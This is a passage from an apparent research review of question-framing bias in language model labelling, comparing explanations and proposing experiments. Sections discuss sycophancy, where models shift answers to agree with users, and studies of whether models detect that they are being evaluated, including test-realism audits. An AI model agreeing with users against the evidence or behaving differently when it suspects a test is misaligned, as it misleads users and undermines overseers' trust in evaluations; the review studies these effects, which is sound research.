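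The table gives the relative change in average bias and accuracy. A change of −100% in bias means the bias disappeared, and a larger decrease means it reversed.

| Questions | Bias, Generic | Accuracy, Generic | Bias, Specific | Accuracy, Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, no examples | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| With context, no examples | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
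| General knowledge, two examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| With context, two examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

The simplest version of the distorted-report view is that a model has a fixed bias toward one answer word. The failure of the Generic correction counts against this version, and so does a change in the bias's direction between data sets. Without examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on the general-knowledge questions, but three of the four leaned toward "no" on the questions with context.

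The Specific correction did much better on bias, but this was almost guaranteed because the method moves the average gap to zero by construction. Accuracy is more informative, and it rose by at most about seven percentage points. That gain is useful to anyone running an evaluation, but it is not enough to show that the bias was hiding sound judgments.

### Why a successful correction is weak evidence

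Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 1.4 too high for every comment in a data set. The model may favor the word "yes". Or, on the typical-answer view, people may answer that question with "yes" four times out of five, which gives odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.4. The model may also treat the question itself as a sign that the comment is probably toxic. Subtracting 1.4 gives the same corrected labels in all three cases. Bhatt and Ivanova similarly write that the bias can be corrected "regardless of its driving mechanism".

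In fact contextual calibration fits the typical-answer view at least as well as it fits this one. Running the prompt on "N/A" is a way to estimate the prior odds of "yes", and dividing removes them. The reversed scoring that Kumar and colleagues used does the same thing by another route, since Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)},$$

and $P(x)$ is the same for every label $y$. A model that mostly wrote usual answers, with some influence from the material, would improve under each of these methods.

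Accuracy gains also depend on the test set. If 80% of the real comments are toxic and the model's prior odds reflect that, removing those odds discards correct information. On a balanced test set, removing them looks like correcting a bias.

A constant offset is only part of the error in newer models. In the stated probabilities that Li and colleagues collected from Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the two "yes" probabilities in a reversed pair differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. The average signed difference was only 0.054, so many of the errors were in opposite directions, and subtracting a constant could not remove them all.

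Defenders of the distorted-report view can reply that the offset varies with the format, the topic and the label. That is probably true, but an offset that varies between questions is hard to distinguish from prior odds that also vary. The view makes a distinct prediction only if its defenders specify what the offset depends on. If it depends on the answer word, then swapping the answer words while keeping the question the same should change the offset, which crossed designs can test. Free-text answers and probes are other ways to look for a verdict that isn't expressed through the answer word.

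### Systems that return decisions instead of text

If generating text caused the bias, a system that generates no text should not have it. A typed decision model takes material, a question and a set of options, and returns a probability for each option in one pass, without generating text. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and others followed within weeks. In the open systems that Azizi and colleagues examined, the software inserts a marker into the input for each option, the network computes one number at each marker, and a softmax converts those numbers into probabilities. These systems resemble the classifiers with one output per class, except that the user supplies the classes with each request.

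Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had eight typed decision models and seven language models decide which of two answers to a question was better. They then tested changes that should not affect the choice. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one with extra words, added an invented citation, rewrote one in an angry or cheerful tone, attached the name of a famous model, or claimed that most people preferred one of them. They also tried adding an irrelevant remark or a note about the identity of the assistant that wrote the answer. In one test they broke the reasoning in the better answer, and there a model erred if it kept its original verdict.

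Their measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that a change alters minus the share that differ when the same prompt is sent again. For the broken reasoning, they count the verdicts that wrongly stay the same. Averaged over twelve tests, the excess was 11.5 verdicts in 100 for the median typed decision model and 9.7 for the median language model of 2026. The two groups overlap, since GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 11.3, higher than four of the eight typed decision models.

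The averages don't show that swapping the answers biased all eight typed decision models and none of the five language models from 2026. Emotional tone affected both kinds. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both kinds also tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues caution that GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have changed more than the tone, so some changed verdicts could be reasonable.

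None of these tests reworded the question, so they measure bias in general, not question-framing bias. Two other results come from reworded questions. Jev gave contradictory answers to 32 of the 480 reversed pairs that Li and colleagues used, nearly always by favouring "yes" both times. It did so less often than Qwen3.8-27B under either readout, but much more often than the small variation between repeated calls would explain. The open systems VON and LAYA did far worse. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, VON and three versions of LAYA returned almost the same probabilities as before. The same answer now meant the opposite, so their verdicts reversed on about 97% to 98% of the items, and VON's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.3%.

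So bias alone does not show that a system is merely generating text, since a system can show strong question-framing bias without writing anything. The same results are also hard to explain on the distorted-report view, because there is no answer word to distort the report. In LAYA at least, one kind of error enters earlier, when the network reads the options. The software gives the network each option as a name followed by a definition. On the support tickets, LAYA's most accurate version scored 74.2% when the options were named "escalate" and "hold" but 89.3% when they were named "A" and "B". Azizi and colleagues deleted the names from the input without changing any weights, and this effect disappeared. When they added names to VON's input, which normally contains only the definitions, VON became sensitive to them. The label was part of what the network read, so it could change the judgment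 itself as well as the report. Ordinary prompts that list the permitted answers also put the labels in the model's input.

The comparison is limited because many typed decision models began as language models. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B and could have inherited biases it learned from predicting text. But inheritance can't fully explain their biases. The claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for Qwen3.8-27B, and 26 and 27 for the two systems built on it. The conversion changed the training, the form of the request and the readout, and removed the short explanation that the language model wrote before its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues could not tell which of these changes caused the difference.

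## The view that the question itself is taken as evidence or as a wish

Lukassen and colleagues told a judge model that most people preferred the worse of two answers, and counted any resulting change of verdict as bias. But a majority's preference is some evidence about which answer is better, and a careful person might give it a little weight. The question-as-evidence view similarly holds that the choice of question is some evidence about which label is right.

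This view covers two claims. The first is that being asked a question is evidence about the material. People seldom ask whether a comment is toxic unless something in it struck them as toxic, so the question gives a model some reason to expect toxicity before it reads the comment. This may be good reasoning. The second claim is that the model fits its answer to what the asker seems to believe or want, even when they need a label rather than agreement. Researchers call this sycophancy.

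The first claim has roots outside AI. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, and therefore saying something relevant, and use this assumption to work out what the speaker means beyond the literal words. He called this implied meaning an implicature. For example, if a diner asks "Is the fish fresh today?", the waiter will gather that the diner has doubts, even though the diner hasn't criticized the fish.

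The psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied this idea to surveys. People filling in a questionnaire usually can't ask what a question means, so they look for clues in how the researcher wrote it. In one experiment, people reported watching more television when the answer scale ran to higher numbers, apparently because they took the middle of the scale to be what an ordinary person watches. On Schwarz's account, they sensibly assumed that the researcher had chosen that scale for a reason. Language models are trained on text by people who reason this way, and may well have learned to treat questions similarly.

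### What being asked adds

Suppose 5% of the comments on a site are toxic, and users ask a model "Is this toxic?" about 60% of the toxic comments and 5% of the others (invented numbers). Before the model reads a comment that someone asked about, the odds that it is toxic are

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.60}{0.05} = \frac{12}{19},$$

which is a probability of about 39%. The first fraction is the base rate. The second is the evidence in the question, meaning how much more often people ask when the comment is toxic than when it isn't.

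Suppose a moderation system puts the same question to every comment. The second fraction becomes 1, and the probability goes back to 5%. A model that learned from conversations to treat the question as a hint would flag too many comments here. So the same shift can be reasonable in a chat but a mistake in a labelling job, and the prompt often doesn't indicate which case applies.

If people on this site answer correctly, the prior odds of "yes" to that question are also 12:19. The typical-answer view and the evidence claim can therefore predict the same number. Under the evidence claim alone, that number comes from an expectation the model forms about the comment because somebody asked. Adding "We ask this about every comment" should remove that expectation. The addition should have less effect on a model that writes the usual reply, although a very good predictor of text would adjust to that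 sentence too.

The two also differ on reversed pairs. Someone who asks "Is this a real user?" is presumably wondering about a test as much as someone who asks "Is this a test?" If both questions make the model more likely to treat the case as a test, it leans towards "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. These answers are biased but consistent. Treating the question as evidence produces contradictions only when the two wordings suggest different things, as may have happened with the video game.

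In the simple form of the typical-answer view, the answer depends on the question, not on who asks it. If the model is sycophantic, its answer should change when the asker seems to want something else, even if the question stays the same. If it agrees in order to win approval, it should also agree less when the asker will never see the answer.

### Asking a model whether it is being tested

The objection to Ivanov and dan_moken's grader was that asking a model about a test hints at one, which is an example of the evidence claim. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* came out of the winter 2025 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its three authors collected 198 prompts and transcripts from benchmarks, their own chat histories and coding sessions, and each rated how real every item looked. They then put 162 questions about the items to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5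 Sonnet and o3-mini, which newer models have long since replaced.

For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the averaged answers correlated with the human ratings at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools. So the material influenced the answers. But the correlation would be the same if the question made every transcript look 20 points more like a test. The report mentions a general tendency to call a setting unreal, and it warns that being asked whether something is an evaluation "increases the chance it is an evaluation".

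When a model was asked a single question, the probabilities it gave didn't match how often the human raters agreed, which the report calls dubious calibration. The average over ten questions was better calibrated. Averaging removes the quirks of particular wordings but not an effect they all share, and the published examples all raise the possibility of a test. Less leading prompts, such as asking the model to make some inferences about its situation, were usually worse at separating tests from real use.

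A comment under the report comes closer to isolating the effect of the hint. The commenter gave Claude Sonnet 4 ordinary coding traffic from inside Anthropic and asked it versions of two of the questions. The first was whether the main purpose was to help a real user or to test the AI. For 94 of 100 prompts, Sonnet 4 answered that the user was real on all three tries. The second was written as if from an auditor, who said that test conversations might have got mixed in with the real ones. It produced many more false alarms, even for sessions that were plainly regular use. The auditor's remark gives the model a reason to expect tests, so more false alarms are what we would expect if the model takes the question as evidence. However, the comment gives no count for the second question, and the model might also have raised more false alarms because it was trying to help the auditor find something.

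Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, avoid the problem by showing a judge model one test transcript and one real one and asking which is the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly, so tests indistinguishable from real use would score 50%. Because the judge knows that exactly one transcript is a test, the question gives it no reason to suspect one more than the other.

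They applied the measure to Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and plays it out with the model under test. In scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on a coding task, the average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tools and codebases.

Kissane and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the realism of single transcripts from 0 to 10, and it confidently rated some real coding sessions as evaluations. Suspicion was much rarer when nobody asked, with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 raising the possibility of a test in only about 1% of their responses to real but harmful user requests. The question seems to explain the gap, but the materials were also different, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

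Comparing pairs introduces another bias, because the judge tends to rate the second transcript as more realistic. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, moving test transcripts from first to second place changed their average win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With Opus 4.5, the change was 7 to 9 points. Averaging over both orders doesn't fully solve this. Sonnet 4.5 still judged the test to be the real transcript in 28% to 45% of pairs, although the scores it gave to transcripts one at a time separated the two groups perfectly. Ranking transcripts by these individual scores also cancels the hint in the question, provided the hint adds the same amount to each score.

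Being asked probably makes these models more suspicious, but none of these experiments measured by how much. Measuring this would require keeping the same transcripts and question and changing only the reason for asking.

### Questions that name an answer

Most labelling questions name one candidate answer, and a model might take that choice as a hint. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics. In one legal case, a person wants to file a small claims action against a chain store and doesn't know which of its offices to name. The right category is "courts", and a plausible wrong one is "consumer".

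Nine older open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, answered between 55% and 62% of neutral four-option questions correctly. They scored 70% to 90% when the wording favoured the right option and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. In the latter case, seven models scored lower than they had on the neutral questions, while Phi-4 and the larger Mistral model scored slightly higher.

Kim and colleagues also varied where the bias entered the question. Naming a wrong option lowered accuracy a lot, especially in small models. Mistral 7B got 27.5% of those questions right, and Llama 3.1 70B got 61.0%. Pointing to a fact that favoured a wrong option did not seem to lower accuracy. Oddly, all nine models scored higher on these questions than on the neutral ones. In the published yes/no example, the question with the misleading fact still names the right answer, because it asks whether this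 is a "courts" question. If the multiple-choice versions also named the right answer, naming an option may have influenced the models more than giving a reason against it.

In their account, the model is "genuinely reasoning from a false presupposition", not giving in to social pressure. The experiment can't show this, because the models had room for only 8 or 16 tokens and wrote out no reasoning. Also, "Is this a consumer question?" only suggests a label, unlike "Why is this a consumer question?", which presupposes that the label is correct.

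No model in the benchmark answered all the yes/no questions correctly for even one case. But each case has more than fifty of these questions, and some are phrased negatively, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" A "yes" to that is ambiguous, so a model could fail a case because of a single reply.

A model may also become more likely to choose an option just because the prompt mentions it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, put one extra sentence in front of multiple-choice questions and measured how far it shifted the log-odds between the model's own answer and the option named. They tested 13 versions of small open models from the Llama 3.1 generation, at different stages of training. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no reason to choose B, but it made B more likely in every version.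 Its effect was between 50% and 100% as large as that of "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B."

If mentioning an option shifts the label only by raising the probability of a particular answer token, the model has inferred nothing about the asker. Such a shift fits the distorted-report view better. In studies like the one by Kim and colleagues, a bare mention of the option would therefore be a better baseline than a question that names no option.

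### Agreeing with the asker

People often word a question in a way that shows which answer they hope for. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) added agreement-seeking expressions to yes/no questions, and many open and commercial models became more likely to answer "Yes". Their analysis suggests that some of this tendency is already present in pretrained models, before developers have rewarded them for replies that people like. That part can't come from training to please people, but the typical-answer view can explain it, since people tend to agree when someone invites them to.

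*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with assertions. The study took 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into plain statements, beliefs and convictions, which made 440 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to them, and two grader models scored each reply from 0 to 15 on five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement.

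Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Some of that gap comes from the design, because a plain question states no opinion for the reply to agree with. The differences among assertions are more informative, because scores rose from statements to beliefs to convictions while the claim stayed the same. Turning an assertion into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic did.

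This evidence suggests that models should agree more the surer a user sounds, but Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found nearly the opposite with tag questions, which end in a short request for agreement. He asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. He asked each question in a neutral form, with "right?" at the end, and with "maybe?" at the end. He also asked about both options of every decision, so that a preference for one option or a constant preference for the word "yes" would cancel out. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers.

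| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Nearly every model agreed more with the tentative tag than with the confident one. One reason may be that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" is a weaker claim and easier to accept. The effect of "right?" depends on the neutral question it is compared with. The tag lowered agreement by 17 points in the last row and by little more than 1 point in the second.

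*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), an earlier analysis of 45 of these models, found that the effect of "right?" ranged from +32 to −32 points and fell from older to newer models. It concluded that models were growing more resistant to bids for agreement. The larger study makes this resistance look less like good judgment. Parikh also tried "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which expresses the same preference without a tag. Agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral wording, the tag lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement by 28 points, while the stated preference raised it by 48.

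In Grice's terms, the tag "right?" implies that the user already holds the view and wants to hear it confirmed. A model that inferred this and resisted it should also have resisted the stated preference, so Parikh concludes that the newer models react to the construction of the request. Many of the older models that agreed more after "right?" seem to have done so mostly because the tag made the word "yes" more likely. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the tag's effect on Qwen2.5-72B dropped from +16 points to 0. The newer models still resisted the tag after this change.

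The 24-point rise doesn't prove that models were trying to please anyone. Someone who has settled on Luna as a cat's name probably likes it better, which is good evidence that it is the better choice for them. In matters of taste, then, treating the question as evidence and treating it as a wish lead to the same answer. These decisions also have no correct answer, so an engineer can't use the percentages to estimate how far a tag would shift a label on a toxic comment. And since many models decline by writing "no", a lower share of "yes" may mean more refusals instead of more disagreement.

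### Testing whether the model believes the asker or humours them

Factual questions allow a cleaner test because a user's belief can be wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The claim was either the user's belief or a statement from a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

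Credible outside sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. These results fit a model that treats claims in its prompt as evidence. Still, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

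Shapira and colleagues then changed who would see the answer: either the user, who could respond, or only an independent grader. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model agrees to win the user's approval.

Two things limit what this experiment shows. Shapira and colleagues told the models in both conditions that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed the motive to please even when the user was watching. Training on human approval could also leave a model with a habit of deferring to users whether or not they are watching. The experiment counts against deliberate flattery, but such a habit would produce the same results.

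If models do treat the user's claim as evidence, teaching them to ignore it may also make them less likely to accept correct suggestions. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models followed suggestions from users and from more credible sources. In half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 followed users 21% of the time and more credible sources 27% of the time, while the figures for Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Much of Opus 5's resistance to users was therefore a general tendency to keep its first answer. When the researchers set a small group of weights that supported sycophancy to zero in open models, the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

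Yao and colleagues found signs of both processes in their older models, in different situations. When the prompt contained both the claim and the question, even base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Ten comparisons of this kind tested the source of the claim and the strength of its wording. In 196 of 200 cases, the result went in the same direction in the base model as it did after further training. This kind of deference evidently starts in pretraining.

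Objections raised after the model had answered had a different effect. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and no alternative, base models mostly kept their answer. Every version with later training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", several of the versions with later training abandoned firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because the same evidence should overturn a weak opinion more easily than a strong one. A labelling prompt normally has a single turn, so the deference from pretraining is more relevant to question-framing bias than the response to later objections.

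Even a model that treats the asker's words as evidence may give them the wrong weight. *BASIL* (2025) compares the probability a model reaches with the one given by Bayes' rule. A sycophantic shift increased the error when the model had already updated too much on the evidence, but nearly always reduced it when the model had updated too little. That improvement was accidental, so better accuracy after a hint in the question doesn't show that the model weighed the hint sensibly.

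## Which experiments could tell the views apart

All three views can explain why a model answers "yes" to both halves of a reversed pair, and testing more reversed pairs will not decide between them. Let $x$ be what a comment contributes to the log-odds of "toxic", and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be what the two questions add to the log-odds of "yes". Then

$$L_{\text{toxic?}} = x + c_1, \qquad L_{\text{non-toxic?}} = -x + c_2.$$

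On the distorted-report view, $x$ is the model's judgment, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are offsets from the answer format. On the typical-answer view, $x$ is the log-likelihood ratio of the comment, and the constants are the log prior odds of "yes" for each question. On the question-as-evidence view, $c_1$ is how much evidence the question "Is it toxic?" gives that the comment is toxic, and $c_2$ is how much evidence "Is it non-toxic?" gives that it isn't. On all three views, the model answers "yes" to both questions when $x$ lies between $-c_1$ and $c_2$, so all three predict contradictory answers on ambiguous comments and consistent answers on clear ones.

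Take the earlier example, in which the log-odds of "yes" were 2.5 for "Is it toxic?" and 0.5 for "Is it non-toxic?" Each view has an explanation:

- Distorted report: $x = 1$ and both constants are 1.5, as before.
- Typical answer: $x = 0$, and the prior odds of "yes" are about 12:1 and 1.6:1. The comment made no difference.
- Question as evidence: $x = -0.5$, $c_1 = 3$ and $c_2 = 0$. The comment looked slightly harmless, but being asked whether it was toxic outweighed that.

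These explanations differ even on which label the comment supports. Collecting more comments doesn't help us choose between them, because we can add the same number to every $x$, subtract it from $c_1$ and add it to $c_2$ without changing any of the log-odds.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) compares "They should" with "They should not" in 14 ethical scenarios and treats large swings between the two wordings as a sign that "surface form rather than semantic content" controls the response. But a large swing shows only that the constants are large compared with $x$, and the constants are semantic too if they come from a hint in the question.

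Researchers who study animal perception have the same problem. If an animal chooses one response more often, its choices alone can't show whether it perceives the stimulus differently or just prefers that response. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* points out that an experimenter can separate perceptual bias from response bias by using two conditions, provided they know how the biases in one condition relate to those in the other.

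In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models whether using a tool was wise and, in reversed versions, whether it was a mistake. They assumed that a preference for "No" was equally strong in both versions, which let them separate it from a reluctance to recommend the tool. For four models, the preference for "No" accounted for nearly all of the apparent reluctance. However, prior odds against "yes" on both questions would give the same result. They found no such preference in Jev, a typed decision model that has no answer word to prefer. That is consistent with a preference for the word itself, but Jev's training also differs from that of the other models, which could also explain the result.

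### Sensitivity and threshold

*The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* describes a person in a dark room who presses a button whenever a faint light appears. When the experimenter introduces a large fine for each missed light, the person presses more often, whether or not there is a light. The paper reports that two out of three consciousness researchers thought such a person would not see the light more often.

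Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates the two things that determine such responses. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes one class from the other. The threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence a positive response requires. For toxic comments, let $H$ be the share of toxic comments that a model labels toxic and $F$ the share of harmless comments that it labels toxic. Dong and colleagues use the standard formulas

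$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better sensitivity, and a negative $c$ means the model calls things toxic too readily.

The table shows invented results for 100 toxic and 100 harmless comments under three wordings. The last column is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread.

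| Wording | Toxic comments labelled toxic | Harmless comments labelled toxic | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Shifts the threshold | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2 | −1 | 0.92 |
| Displaces the material | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

In the second row, the wording adds the same amount to every comment's log-odds. The ranking of the comments stays the same, so moving the cut-off would restore the original accuracy. In the last row, the wording changes some comments' log-odds more than others', so many comments swap places in the ranking and no cut-off can restore the original accuracy.

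To measure the ranking, an experimenter needs a score for each comment, not just a label. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then varies the cut-off from 0 to 1. Temperature should stay the same, because *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that it altered both sensitivity and threshold.

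In the simple forms of all three views, changing the wording adds a constant to the log-odds, so the ranking of the comments should stay the same. A worse ranking would be evidence against all three. It might mean that the wording changes how the model processes particular comments, for instance by giving more weight to vagueness under one wording and to concrete steps under the other.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured the threshold $c$ and the sensitivity $d'$ of small open models that judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Reversing the order of the answer options mostly shifted the threshold: $c$ changed by 0.78 on average, while $d'$ changed by only 0.16, in no consistent direction. But some models also had a problem that a threshold shift could not cause. For example, the chat version of Qwen3 8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, which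 means it tended to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

However, the ranking can change for reasons other than how the model reads the material. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) used token probabilities to rank models' answers by how likely they were to be correct. Measuring those probabilities after the word "Guess:" instead of in a bare context raised the average area under the curve from 0.568 to 0.757, and the ranking improved in all 20 settings. So a format can also distort the report by different amounts for different items.

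### Neutral labels and free text

An experimenter can test whether an offset comes from the answer word by asking "Is this comment toxic?" and telling the model to answer A if it is and B if it isn't. However, letters also bias the answer. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) found that swapping the meanings of A and B had a large effect, and therefore randomised the assignment. Testing every comment with both assignments, each in both printed orders, and averaging the results is safer still. Alternatively, the model can answer in its own words, and a second model can record the decision.

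If the offset is a preference for the word "yes", it should disappear when the model has to answer with letters instead. If the model treats the question as evidence, the offset should remain, because the question hasn't changed. The typical-answer view allows either result. A habit of writing "yes" after such questions should fade when the prompt rules out that word, but a habit of affirming could transfer to whichever letter means "yes". An offset that remains therefore can't distinguish the typical-answer view from the question-as-evidence view. Huang ran this test on ten recent models and found that the offset disappeared in some and remained in others.

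### Telling the model that a coin chose the wording

In the invented moderation example, users asked "Is this toxic?" 12 times as often about a toxic comment as about a harmless one. A model that learned this would add $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$ to its log-odds that a comment is toxic when it sees that question. If the model is told that a coin toss chose between "Is it toxic?" and "Is it non-toxic?", the wording is no longer evidence about the comment, so contradictions that came from this inference should become rarer.

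Even with the coin toss, somebody may have picked this comment for a question about toxicity, which makes toxicity more likely under both wordings. That hint doesn't cause contradictions, because it raises $c_1$ and lowers $c_2$ by the same amount. To remove it, the prompt would also have to say that every comment gets one of these questions.

Merely mentioning the other wording might make a model more consistent, so every version of the prompt should quote both questions. The versions would differ only in one sentence about how the question was selected:

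1. A coin toss selected the question.
2. A moderator who had read the comment selected the question.
3. No explanation.

On the question-as-evidence view, the offset should be largest with the moderator and smallest with the coin. The distorted-report view predicts the same result for all three versions, and the typical-answer view predicts little difference, so a null result would not distinguish between these two views. A null result could also mean that the model ignored the sentence, which the moderator version helps to check.

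Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The closest evidence concerns how models use other statistical information in a prompt. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in a study were AI-written. Changing 20% to 80% should shift an ideal observer's log-odds by $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. The six base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After further training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. The shift also depended on the phrasing. For the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the human share first. A model might therefore treat the question as evidence and still respond too weakly or too strongly to the coin toss, so comparing the coin with the moderator is more informative than checking whether the offset reaches exactly zero.

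### Attributing the question to someone else

The coin toss tests whether the choice of question gives information about the comment. To test whether the model is trying to satisfy the asker, one prompt could say that a student wrote the question for a class exercise, has no preference about the reply and will never see it. A second prompt would say that the user wrote the question and is waiting for the answer.

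The experimenter should also vary whether the question's writer had read the comment. If the offset comes from a wish to please, it should disappear when the student wrote the question, whether or not the student had read the comment. If it comes from an inference about the material, it should disappear only if the student hadn't read the comment. The distorted-report view predicts no change in any of these versions, and the typical-answer view predicts little change.

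Nobody seems to have run this design with question wordings either, but several experiments have varied who makes a claim. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that seven models were on average 13.6% more sycophantic in response to "I believe" than to "they believe". *BASIL* measured the same contrast in log-odds. When the prompt said that a named third party expected an outcome, Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted towards it by 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Replacing that person with "I" added another 0.07, so attributing the expectation to the user had a real but small effect. For the older and much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, released in 2024, the figures were −0.08 and 0.62.

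These experiments also show where the design could go wrong. *BASIL* treats a third party's opinion as a possible hint about the user's own, since a user who quotes only one opinion may share it. A question the user passes on from somebody else could be a similar hint. Sycophantic agreement also varied with tone in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), from 93% with a casual prompt to 5% with a neutral one and 2% with one framed for an expert. An attribution could therefore reduce agreement just by making the prompt more formal.

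Shapira and colleagues varied whether the user would see the answer. They checked separately that the models understood whether the user would see it and used that information when it mattered. A study of third-party questions would need a similar check.

Both designs also need many paraphrases. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) added one framing cue to 1,024 versions of a question about choosing a flight. The cue's effect depended on the version, so a researcher who had picked a different reasonable wording could have reported the opposite result.

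### Training on lopsided answers

The typical-answer view makes a causal claim about training data, so the most direct test is to change the data. An experimenter could prepare two copies of a model's training data that ask about the same comments in two ways, such as "Would you say that...?" and "Is it the case that...?" In the first copy, "Would you say that...?" mostly precedes true statements about the comments, so the usual answer is "yes", while "Is it the case that...?" mostly precedes false ones, so the usual answer is "no". The second copy reverses this. Both copies contain equally many "yes" and "no" answers, all of them correct, and differ only in the usual answer to each wording.

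After training, the experimenter uses both forms to ask about new comments. The typical-answer view predicts that each model will lean towards the answer that was usual for that form in its training, and that it will still do so when A and B replace "yes" and "no". A fixed preference for the word "yes" should be the same for both forms. If training creates a preference for "yes" that depends on the form, the distorted-report view predicts that this preference will disappear when the labels are A and B.

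The question-as-evidence view also predicts that the lean will carry over, because the form has become a real clue to whether the statement is true. Adding the coin-toss sentence after training could tell the views apart, because a model that uses the form as a clue should then lean less.

Any fine-tuning on short answers may change a model's behaviour, so the experiment needs controls. Laubrock's training study about AI-written text included a version with random labels and another in which the model answered an unrelated yes/no question about the same texts.

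### Copying activations between wordings

An experimenter can also run the model on the same comment with two wordings of the question and copy part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. The question has to come before the comment, because in an ordinary language model the state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. If the comment came first, its states would be identical in both runs and copying them would change nothing.

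One experiment would copy the model's internal states at the comment's tokens from the "Is it toxic?" run into the "Is it non-toxic?" run. If the question changed what the model expected of the comment, the second run's verdict should move towards the first's. On the other two views, the offset comes from the question or the answer format rather than the reading of the comment, so the verdict should change little.

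A null result would not rule out the question-as-evidence view, because the hint may reach the answer by another route. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a user's stated opinion reaches the last token of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves its answer. Copying the state at that token would copy such a hint, but it might also copy which question the model is answering, so the model could correctly answer the question from the prompt the state came from instead of the one it was given.

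Laubrock copied states between training stages of the same model, and some of the hybrids performed worse or better than both originals. So a changed answer can also be a side effect of the copying.

### What each view predicts

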